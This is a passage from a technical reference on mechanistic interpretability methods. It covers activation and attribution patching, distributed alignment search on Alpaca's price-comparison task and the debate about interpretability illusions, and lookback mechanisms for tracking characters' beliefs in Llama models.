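Lieberum and colleagues looked mostly at the last token of the prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* looked at earlier tokens too, in Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, and proposed two stages. The model first chooses an option, soon after reading the list, and attaches a letter to it only when it is about to answer. (Models this small can now do the task, which fits Lieberum and colleagues' suggestion that the smaller Chinchillas had simply seen too few multiple-choice questions in training.)

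The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict the winning option from the residual stream, then shuffled the letters while keeping the answer texts in place. The classifiers could identify the winning option's position but not its new letter at the line break after the last option, while near the end of "Answer: (" they could identify the letter but not the position.

The patching results support the second stage better than the first. Patching the part of the residual stream that the classifiers read had almost no effect at the line break after the last option, but a large effect at the final bracket. The model may not use the information about the winning option at that line break, or may use it in another form.

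A different experiment gives better evidence for the first stage. At the line break after each option, the researchers found a direction that indicates whether that option is right. They patched it between prompts whose right answers had different letters, so that the patch marked the option with the clean prompt's letter as right. This restored 75–87% of that letter's logit in Llama and 38–45% in Qwen, so marking an option as right makes the model more likely to output its letter. When they matched the options by text instead, the patch restored little or none of the logit, as expected, because the same text is right in both prompts and there is hardly any difference to patch.

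*MIB* tests a similar account with interchange interventions. Its causal model has one variable for the position of the right answer and another for the letter to output. Suppose the base prompt labels its answers A to D, and the prompt that supplies the patched activations labels them Q to T and has its right answer in fourth place. Patching the position should then make the model output D, the fourth label in the base prompt, while patching the letter should make it output T.

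The next section describes a method that uses training to find the right directions. On school science questions, this method got the predicted output for the position variable 88% of the time in Gemma-2 2B and 84% in Llama 3.1 8B, at the best layer. This is direct evidence that these models compute a position and then look up its label. It doesn't show how they compute the position, because the causal model treats that step as a lookup table.

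### Counting the runs

Each patch needs its own run of the model, so the cost of a sweep depends on how finely the experimenter divides the model. For Chinchilla and a single pair of 1,024-token prompts, the counts are:

| Patched activation | Runs |
|---|---|
| Each head, at all positions together | 5,120 |
| Residual stream, at each layer and position | 81,920 |
| Each head, at each position | 5.2 million |
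| Each MLP neuron, at each position | 2.7 billion |

At 1,000 runs per second, the last row would take a month, and a proper experiment needs many prompt pairs. Lieberum and colleagues avoided most of this computation by patching only the components they had found with a faster method. But that method measures direct contributions to the output, so it is bad at finding components that affect the output through other components, such as the content gatherers.

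### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates every patch in the table at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains it as replacing the model with a straight-line approximation. Let *m* be the metric, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation *a* with the rest of the input held fixed. The true effect of the patch is *m*(*a*_clean) − *m*(*a*_corrupted). If the change in the activation is small, then

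effect ≈ (*a*_clean − *a*_corrupted) · gradient of *m* at *a*_corrupted

The gradient gives the rate at which the metric changes with each entry of the activation. One backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradients for all activations, so the sweep takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that covering every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL this way needs about 30,000 times less computation than patching.

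The estimate is exact when the metric is linear. Suppose a head's output has two entries, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and the metric is *m* = 0.5*a*₁ − 0.2*a*₂. If the output is (1, 0) in the corrupted run and (3, 1) in the clean run, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8. Patching gives (1.5 − 0.2) − 0.5, which is also 0.8.

Now suppose a head chooses between two tokens. Its attention weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^−*x*), where *x* is the first token's attention score minus the second's, and the metric is 4 times that weight. Let *x* be −6 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run. The weight rises from 0.002 to 0.881, so the true effect is 3.51. But at *x* = −6 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0025, so attribution patching would estimate the effect as 8 × 0.0025 × 4 = 0.08 and make the head look unimportant.

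The direction of patching matters here as well, because the same head gets a very bad estimate in one direction and a good one in the other. Patching the corrupted score into the clean run has a true effect of −3.51, and the slope of 0.105 at *x* = 2 gives an estimate of −3.36.

When Nanda tested the method on the sentences about John and Mary, it worked well for head outputs but badly for the residual stream and the first MLP layer, where patches make larger changes. Nanda recommends using it to find candidate components, which researchers should then test with actual activation patching. A false alarm then leads to only one extra patch, but a component that the estimate misses is a bigger problem because nobody will check it.

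### Missed components and corrections

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. One is the saturation in the example above. Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and uses the straight-line approximation only for what comes after. In the example, this gives (0.881 − 0.002) × 4, the right answer. The correction for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

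The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. Suppose a component directly raises the metric by 1.0 but lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the approximation puts the indirect effect at −0.99, the estimate is 0.01, so a 24% error in one part hides 95% of the total. AtP\* makes this less likely by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Cancellation depends heavily on the prompts, so this correction helps less when researchers average over many of them.

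Kramár and colleagues also check for components that AtP\* has missed by patching random groups of the remaining ones and calculating how large any single effect could still be. They tested their methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, and mention Chinchilla only as an example of how much computation patching takes at scale.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such repairs address only part of the problem. If δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric, the error is

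error = ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

H reflects how the rest of the network responds to the patch. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between H and the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, and using that curvature to correct the estimates made them much worse. They instead calculate δᵀHδ directly, which takes one more backward pass for each component.

This correction can still fail for large changes. In the attention example, the true value is 3.51, but the correction raises the estimate only from 0.08 to 0.39 because the curve bends much more sharply further along. To fix this, Zhang and Wang divide the change into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, the estimate becomes 3.68.

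The errors below are for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects. On the task with John and Mary in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell from 19.8% to 8.4% with a single correction and to 3.5% with five steps. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, it fell only from 60.8% to 56.9%, so the method is far from a general solution. In one small model, the single correction more than doubled the error.

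Correcting every component takes a lot of compute, so Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and correct only the components with a high ratio. In GPT-2 small, this gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the compute. On the same task, head 4.11, one of the Previous Token heads in the published circuit, ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching. The correction moved it up to 12th.

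Guided-AP, a newer method from *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), uses real patches to correct the estimates. The errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of components, takes the median error, and shifts the other estimates by that amount. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. The paper also tests the method on a model with 32 billion parameters.

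Even if these methods were perfect, they would only reproduce the effects of single patches, which miss interactions. So accurate estimates don't guarantee a faithful circuit, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang point out.

### How the methods rank

*MIB* compares methods by the circuits they produce. Each method ranks the model's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, and measures the faithfulness of each circuit. The score is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across these sizes, so 0 is best.

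| Method | John and Mary, GPT-2 small | John and Mary, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

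The last method averages the gradient over five points between the two inputs instead of using only one end. *MIB* ranks it best overall, but without the result for the John and Mary task in Qwen, ordinary attribution patching has a slightly better average on this score.

Patching each connection was too slow for the larger models. In Qwen, it also did much worse than its approximations, which is surprising because it measures exactly what they estimate. This may be because the researchers ran it on fewer examples. But patching also scores each connection with all the others intact, while testing a circuit involves removing many at once. On a small model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the connections worse than random. A more accurate estimate of single patches therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a better circuit.

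A competition later in 2025 used the same benchmark. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well.

### Running experiments on the largest open models

The first obstacle with very large models is loading them. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, spread over several machines. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) surveyed 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 61% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, although far better open models were available.

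NNsight is a programming library in which a researcher describes an intervention, such as overwriting one head's output. NDIF is a shared service that keeps large models loaded and runs these interventions for many users. It can also calculate the logit difference, so it doesn't have to send large activations back and forth. In tests with models of up to 66 billion parameters, using NDIF was faster than loading the model oneself when the model had about 3 billion parameters or more.

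This removes the work of setting up the model, but a sweep still needs just as many runs. Patching a batch of 32 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B took about a third of a second on a machine with four H100 GPUs. At that rate, patching each of the model's 1,024 attention heads would take about six minutes, and patching each of its roughly 459,000 MLP neurons would take almost two days, even without patching token positions separately.

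The largest published effort of this kind mostly recorded activations instead of patching them. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes work on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. The company modified a program built to serve the model quickly to also save the residual stream at one layer. A machine with eight GPUs could process 14,000 tokens per second, and ten such machines could record 3 billion activations in six hours. The compressed data took up about 33 terabytes.

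Recording activations is much easier than patching them because it doesn't change the run. A single pass over a text gives the activations for all its tokens, and many unrelated texts can share a batch. Patching requires a new run for each intervention, and the software has to write each value into the correct text at the correct point in the run. Attribution patching needs a backward pass, which software for serving models normally doesn't provide.

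Goodfire used the recordings to train a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into a small number of directions from a large learned set. The engineers then strengthened or weakened some of these directions while the model was reasoning. This is an intervention on a trillion-parameter model, but Goodfire does not report a patching sweep or propose an algorithm.

A coarse sweep at this scale may be quick. Patching 5,000 heads one at a time on a 100-token prompt means processing 500,000 tokens, which would take about 36 seconds if patched runs were as fast as Goodfire's recordings. The software is therefore probably the main difficulty in patching heads, though the number of runs is still the main difficulty in patching individual neurons.

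None of this helps outside researchers study closed models, because patching requires access to the activations. Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon that lets its own researchers inspect and modify large models.

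## Price comparison in Alpaca 7B

*Interpretability at Scale* started with algorithms and looked for them in a model, whereas most of the experiments so far started with components and worked towards an algorithm. Researchers at Stanford wrote down four algorithms for checking a price against two bounds. They then searched Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter Llama with extra training to follow instructions, for the variables that each algorithm requires. Two of the algorithms matched the model well. However, the search trains part of the experiment to produce a match, and researchers have argued ever since about how much a match proves.

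### The task and four candidate algorithms

Each prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price, such as 3.50 dollars. All amounts were between 0.00 and 9.99 dollars. The two bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart because Alpaca made too many mistakes when the gap was smaller or larger. It answered 85% of the prompts correctly. The researchers had trouble finding even this task because the open models of the time failed at most problems that need an intermediate step.

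They proposed four causal models:

- *Left boundary* has one true-or-false variable, which records whether the price is above the lower bound. The output combines this with a check against the upper bound.
- *Left and right boundaries* has two such variables, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound". The output is yes if both are true.
- *Midpoint distance* computes the midpoint of the bounds. The output is yes if the price is no further from the midpoint than half the gap between the bounds.
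- *Bracket identity* stores both bounds as a single interval and checks the price against it.

All four give the right answer to every prompt, so Alpaca's answers alone can't distinguish them.

### Learning which directions to swap

An interchange intervention needs a place to patch, and a variable may not have one or more entries of a vector to itself. It may instead correspond to a direction that mixes many entries. To patch only what lies along a direction *v* of length 1, the experimenter computes

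patched = base + (*v* · source − *v* · base) *v*

where "base" is the activation in the run that receives the patch and "source" is the activation in the run that supplies it. For example, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8), the base (5, 0) and the source (0, 5). The base has 3 units along *v* and the source has 4, so the patch adds one unit of *v* and gives (5.6, 0.8). Both entries change, although the patch transfers only one quantity.

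Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by training. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the intervention as rotating both activations, swapping some of the rotated coordinates, and rotating back before the model continues. For each pair of prompts, the causal model predicts the output after the swap. Training adjusts the rotation, but not the language model, to make that output more likely.

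Alpaca's residual stream has 4,096 entries, so the rotation is a matrix of 16.8 million numbers. The researchers trained it on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others. In standard DAS, the experimenter chooses how many coordinates to swap, but the researchers' version, Boundless DAS, learns this number along with the rotation. In successful searches, each variable took up 5–10% of the space. They ran a separate search for each causal model, at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt.

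### One interchange by hand

An example from the paper's appendix shows how a swap can distinguish the four causal models. The base prompt has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50. The source prompt has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The right answer to both is no. The table shows how swapping each variable should affect the base answer.

| Swapped variable | Base value | Source value | Predicted answer |
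|---|---|---|---|
| Above the lower bound | false | true | Yes |
| Below the upper bound | true | false | No |
| Midpoint | 5.00 | 6.00 | No |
| Bracket | 2.50–7.50 | 3.50–8.50 | No |

In the top row, the patched run should treat 1.50 as above the lower bound, and 1.50 is also below 7.50, so the answer becomes yes. The midpoint model still predicts no, because 1.50 is 4.50 away from the new midpoint and half the gap is 2.50.

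The "yes" is informative because Alpaca outputs "no" for both prompts without patching. If the patch only copied the source prompt's answer, the output would still be "no".

### How well the algorithms fit

The table gives the highest interchange intervention accuracy that each causal model reached at any layer and token. The baselines are approximate scores with a random rotation. The last two models have higher baselines because their swaps change the right answer less often.

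| Causal model | Best accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Left and right boundaries | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Midpoint distance | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The boundary models clearly did better. Their accuracy was high around layer 10 just after the price, low at the next few tokens, and high again at the last token in later layers. The researchers conclude that Alpaca makes the comparisons soon after processing the price and later copies the results to the last token.

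The low scores of the other two models count against their variables only at the places tested. The bounds come before the price in the prompt, but the search covered only the price and later tokens. Alpaca could hold the bracket or its midpoint at an earlier token and read it from there, and this search would not find it.

The scores also leave some doubt about how Alpaca combines the two comparisons. A price can't be both below the lower bound and above the upper one, so the two variables are never both false on real prompts. On those prompts, "yes if both variables are true" therefore gives the same answers as "yes if the variables match". The rules give different answers when a swap makes both variables false, but if the researchers drew prices and bounds at random within their limits, only about 7% of single-variable swaps would do this. Because the best score for the two-variable model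 leaves 14% of swaps unexplained, we would need a separate score for these cases to tell which rule Alpaca uses.

### Altered prompts and untrained models

If the rotation had only learned quirks of its training prompts, it should fail on different ones. The researchers therefore reused learned rotations on altered prompts:

- They trained a left-boundary rotation on prompts with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51. Accuracy was 0.94 on the old bounds and 0.95 on the new ones.
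- They put irrelevant sentences in front of the instruction, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." The two-variable model still scored 0.83.
- They asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". The best score was again 0.83, although accuracy fell in the last few layers at the final token.

The results with new bounds show that the swapped coordinates don't depend on one particular lower bound. Changing the answer words shows that, before the last layers, these coordinates don't simply hold the word "Yes" or "No".

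The result is harder to interpret for prompts that Alpaca gets wrong. The two-variable model scored 0.71 on 1,000 of these. The researchers suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on them and narrowly misses the right answer. But the rotation was trained to produce the causal model's answers, so it may also be making Alpaca give answers that it wouldn't reach by itself. The left-boundary score of 0.90, which is above Alpaca's accuracy of 85%, raises the same concern.

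As a control, the researchers ran the search on the first layer of a Llama with random weights. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token, while always giving the most common answer would score 66%. They even found directions that made this model output "dog" or "give" instead of "yes" or "no". On the altered prompts, accuracy fell to 0%. Accuracy on the altered prompts is therefore much better evidence than the original score. Lin and Liu included the study in their audit of ten papers and recorded no falsifiability test for it, which seems harsh given this control.

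### A patch that uses a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues raised a different objection, which is that a patch can produce the predicted output without touching the route that the model normally uses. Their example is a network that copies a number *x* from input to output. Its hidden vector is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is

0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

Here *h*₃ carries the number. Changing *h*₁ doesn't affect the output. Changing *h*₂ would, but *h*₂ is always 0 on real inputs, so it is called dormant.

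Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, which gives hidden vectors of (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We patch along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. By the formula above, the patch adds (2, 2, 0), so the hidden vector becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

We would see the same result if the direction held the number, and this works for any pair of inputs. But *h*₃ still has its old value of 1. The patch reads the difference between the inputs from *h*₁, where it has no effect, and writes part of it into *h*₂, where it affects the output.

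Real MLP layers have enough unused dimensions for this to happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space can't affect its output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal that the S-Inhibition heads send to the Name Movers in the sentences about John and Mary. They searched the hidden values of the MLP in layer 8, which seems to play little part in the task, and the residual stream after that layer. A drop of 100% in the table means the two names end up with equal logits on average.

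| Patched in GPT-2 small | Drop in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction seems to hold the signal, but replacing the whole MLP activation has the opposite effect, and most of the direction's influence depends on a disconnected part, meaning one that doesn't itself affect the rest of the model. The residual stream direction passes both checks, where the disconnected part is the one that doesn't affect the Name Movers' queries. Makelov and colleagues also found effective directions after giving the MLP random weights, which suggests that such directions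 come from the geometry of the space rather than from anything the MLP learned.

An MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel out, and patching one could reveal it. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because they expect to find directions with this patching effect in almost any MLP between two communicating components.

### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes all five Alpaca study authors, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider these directions real facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations.

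Their main example uses the same small network. The direction (0, 0, 1) picks out *h*₃, which carries the number. Removing the part that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5, so the genuine direction seems to fail.

This failure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patches along directions of length 1. Rescaling the vector removes the failure, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the failure worse. The patched vector becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. After rescaling, the misleading direction also passes the test, because only one direction remains in this network once we remove everything that can't affect the output. The test can't separate the two directions here, so Wu and colleagues are right that it isn't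 a general definition of an illusion.

Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as a failure to find the variable. A large drop in logit difference can also come from a tiny change in probability. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one that supplies half of it still matters.

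Makelov and colleagues also reported misleading directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to make the model return the source prompt's answer, and would probably not work for other facts.

When Wu and colleagues ran their own search on the John and Mary sentences, they found the position signal with 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8, but with only 4% in the MLP. No single attention head in that layer was enough. Heads 8.6 and 8.10, the published circuit's two layer 8 S-Inhibition heads, together scored less than 20%. This suggests the signal is spread more widely than the circuit implies.

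The two groups agree on where the signal is but disagree on what to call the MLP direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because everything the model adds at a token position has to pass through it. The Alpaca experiments did this and reached much higher accuracy than the disputed MLP direction. The objection is therefore less serious for Alpaca, although information at other tokens could still bypass the patch.

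### Why the limit on the map matters

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of a match between a network and a causal model doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the experimenter may use any reversible function to convert activations into coordinates. They call this function an alignment map. They proved that some map then gives a perfect match between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

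1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The price task shows roughly why this works. Suppose a map turns each activation into a code, with one slot for "above the lower bound" and the rest for everything else. Swapping that slot between two prompts can give a code that no real prompt produces. An unrestricted map can convert this code back into any activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. Assumption 3 guarantees that such an activation exists. The map can therefore contain the whole algorithm, so a match between the network's answers and the algorithm's predictions is not evidence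 that the network contains it.

Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find such a map, since the proof only shows that one exists. They used small reversible neural networks as maps. One task extends the four-input example from the start of this reference. With a rotation as the map, accuracy for the algorithm that compares the inputs in pairs fell sharply at the third layer. With a reversible network as the map, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer, and it was above 80% even when the network being studied had random weights. Accuracy for another algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed near 50% with every map. They think their maps were too small for that algorithm.

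They also tested Pythia language models on sentences like those about John and Mary, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. The most flexible maps matched the algorithm almost perfectly in models with random weights, and less well in fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters that never learned the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to a perfect match only after the model had learned the task.

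The flexible maps failed on test sentences with names that weren't in the training sentences, apparently because they had learned to handle particular names instead of finding a general variable. It is therefore essential to test on new kinds of prompt, such as the Alpaca study's altered prompts.

The Alpaca experiment supports the claim that the model holds the results of two comparisons in linear subspaces of its residual stream, where later layers use them. It doesn't support the more general claim that Alpaca computes two comparisons. The restriction to linear maps is part of the claim because, if any map were allowed, a model with random weights could pass the same test.

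But we don't know in advance that a model stores its variables linearly. A search limited to rotations will miss any that it stores in other ways, while a search without limits can find variables that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how much to limit the search. They lean towards rotations because the resulting scores follow the model's own performance more closely, but say they can't justify this preference formally.

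*Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that even linear maps can mislead by combining causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the proposed variable. With a somewhat more flexible map, the experimenters could make a subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### States that no prompt produces

Both the dormant pathway and the unrestricted map rely on activations that the network never produces on its own. Grant and colleagues found that methods including DAS create such activations in real models. Activations patched with DAS were further from natural activations than two natural samples were from each other, even when the interventions affected behaviour as predicted.

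High interchange intervention accuracy therefore doesn't show that the patched states are realistic, and for some algorithms they can't be. If a swap makes both of the proposed Alpaca variables false, the patched state represents a price that is both below the lower bound and above the upper bound, which no prompt can describe. But such swaps could show how Alpaca combines the two comparisons, so banning unnatural states would rule out one of the most useful tests of the algorithm.

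### Statistical guarantees

Accuracy on a sample of swaps is also only an estimate. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes attaching a statistical guarantee to it. If the experimenter fixes the number of tests *n* in advance, the simplest 95% margin of error is

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2*n*)

For the 1,000 test examples in the Alpaca study, this gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points. The published scores are the best over many layers, tokens and random seeds, so the margin should be wider. Dividing the 5% error rate among 200 comparisons widens it to 6.7 points. The two-variable model's 0.86 would then be at least 0.793, and the bracket model's 0.72 at most 0.787. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between them, although these bounds are only 0.006 apart. The difference between the boundary models' scores of 0.86 and 0.90 is small enough to be sampling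 error.

The formula fails if the experimenter keeps checking the results and stops when they look good. Asiaee instead uses intervals that stay valid at every sample size. The most efficient version works like a series of bets against a proposed value for the true accuracy. The bettor starts with one dollar and can never go into debt. If the proposed value is correct, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, so the experimenter can reject any value for which the bettor reaches 20 dollars. The experimenter can also concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, as long as the calculation corrects for how often they come up.

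The guarantee applies only to the kind of swap the experimenter chose. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time. At 50%, they agreed only 69% of the time. A claim that an explanation is "99% accurate" is therefore incomplete unless it describes the swaps.

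Asiaee also says that the method can't show whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. On the John and Mary sentences, restoring a 3-head circuit in GPT-2 small recovered 96.4% of the clean behaviour, and restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2%. The method certified that both circuits recovered at least 95%, after 840 tests for the smaller one and 357 for the larger one.

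## Tracking characters' beliefs in Llama 3 70B and 405B

The Alpaca result came from a fairly small model and depended on a trained rotation. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira et al., 2025) tested a longer algorithm in Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-14B. The algorithm describes how a model works out what a character in a story believes. The main experiments patch whole residual stream vectors, so no trained map could have produced the match between model and algorithm.

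### Who knows what is in the cup

Psychologists often test children's understanding of beliefs with a story about Sally, who puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Prakash and colleagues wrote simpler stories in which they could change one detail at a time. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt includes the question, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?"

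The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and that the model should output "unknown" if the character has no belief. The right answer is therefore "coffee" for the cup and "unknown" for the bottle. Some stories add sentences such as "Carla can observe Bob's actions", which changes the answer for the bottle to "beer".

The containers' contents never change in these stories, so no character holds a false belief as Sally does. The stories test whether a model can track what each character knows. Patching requires a task that the model does reliably. Llama 3 70B answered 95% of the questions correctly without the sentences about visibility and 92% with them. The 405B model scored 88% without them and 97% with them, while Llama 3.1 8B scored only 72% and 31%. The patching experiments used only stories whose questions the model answered correctly.

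### Two copies of a label

The proposed algorithm repeatedly uses an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a *lookback*. The model copies a label to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside some stored information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token computes its query from the pointer. The query matches a key computed from the address, so the head copies the payload to the later token.

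The labels record order, meaning whether something is the first or second character, object or drink. For the question about Carla and the cup, the algorithm is:

1. Label Bob, the bottle and beer "first", and label Carla, the cup and coffee "second".
2. Copy Carla's and the cup's labels to the token "coffee", beside the drink's own label. Do the same for Bob, the bottle and beer.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copy their labels to the last token of the prompt. Match them to the copies at "coffee", and fetch the drink's label, "second". This is the *binding lookback*.
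4. Match that label to the one at "coffee", and fetch the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*.

The model reads from left to right, so it processes the earlier text before it reaches the question. It may therefore help to store information where the model can retrieve it for any later question, even though fetching a label before the word seems roundabout.

### Testing the steps

The table shows how patches should change the answer to the question about Carla and the cup. Without patching, the answer is "coffee". Prakash and colleagues ran each experiment on 80 pairs of prompts at every layer (Llama 3 70B has 80 layers) and measured interchange intervention accuracy.

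| Part of the algorithm | Second prompt | Patched tokens | Predicted answer | Layers where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer payload | Carla acts first, and the drinks are new (hers is tea) | Last token | Tea | After 56 |
| Answer pointer | Same as above | Last token | Beer | 34–52 |
| Binding address and payload | Same story with its two sentences in reverse order | Both drinks | Beer | 33–38 |
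| Original labels | Carla acts first, and the drinks are new | Characters and objects, with the drinks frozen | Beer | 20–34 |

The first result held in all 80 cases, but patching the last token this late would work under almost any account of how the model tracks beliefs. The second result is much more informative. Patching the same token at an earlier layer makes the model say "beer", which isn't the right answer to either prompt, so the patched vector can't simply contain the word "tea". It seems to contain a reference to the first drink, which later layers look up in the original story.

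For the third row, the researchers replaced the vector for each drink with the vector for the same word in the reversed story. "Beer" then carries the labels for second place, so the model should answer "beer" when asked about the second character and the second object. This worked best in layers 33–38, which suggests that the last token receives something from the drinks long before it receives the answer, as the algorithm requires. However, this range seems too short. The answer lookback happens only in layers 52–56 and also uses labels that this patch swaps, so if the algorithm is right, patching at layer 45 should still produce "beer".

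The fourth experiment includes a control in which the drinks' activations are not frozen. Patching the characters and objects gives Carla the label "first". With the drinks' activations frozen, that label leads to "beer". If the model recomputes them instead, the address at "coffee" changes along with the pointer, so the two still match and the answer should stay the same. Without freezing, accuracy for the change to "beer" was low, which is good evidence that the model copies a label from one source to two places.

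Separate patches show that the character's label and the object's label are distinct. When the question pairs a character with the other character's container, the model answers "unknown". Changing only the order label of the character in the question makes the model name a drink instead.

The evidence for two successive lookbacks is less direct. In these stories, the first character always uses the first object and the first drink. The last token could therefore hold the drink's label in layers 34–52, as in the proposed algorithm, or it could still hold the character's and object's labels. Either would lead to "beer" in the second row. A story that mentions the drinks in a different order from the characters might distinguish the two.

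### When one character can see the other

When a story includes a sentence about who can see whom, the algorithm adds a *visibility lookback*. The model creates a label for that sentence, keeps one copy there, and sends another to the tokens that follow. Those tokens use their copy to fetch information about the character who was seen.

In the original prompt, Carla can't see what Bob does, so the model answers "unknown" when asked what Carla believes the bottle contains. In the second prompt Carla can see Bob, and patching should change the original answer to "beer". Patching the visibility sentence produced this change in layers 10–23, while patching the question and answer tokens produced it only after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone in the layers between, but patching both sets of tokens together worked from layer 10 onwards.

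Prakash and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch, in which each separate patch changes only the address or only the pointer, so the lookback fails. But the gap could also appear if visibility information moved gradually, some of it before the patch and some after. The success of the combined patch doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the patch covers every token after the story, including all those that could carry the information.

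The payload's contents are also uncertain. Accuracy fell when the researchers stopped the second visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, and it stayed low even when they restored attention after the layers where character labels form. They speculate that the payload includes the order label of the character who was seen, but they can't identify the payload precisely with only two characters.

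### What carried over to the 405B model

Prakash and colleagues repeated the whole-vector patches for all three lookbacks on Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and concluded that both models use the same mechanism as Llama 3 70B. The layer ranges above are for the 70B model.

In the 70B model, the researchers also made more precise patches. They trained a mask to choose, from a fixed set of directions, the part of a vector that holds each variable, and patched only that part. They did not repeat this in the 405B model because it required too much compute, so the evidence for that model shows which tokens and layers carry the information, but not which part of the vector.

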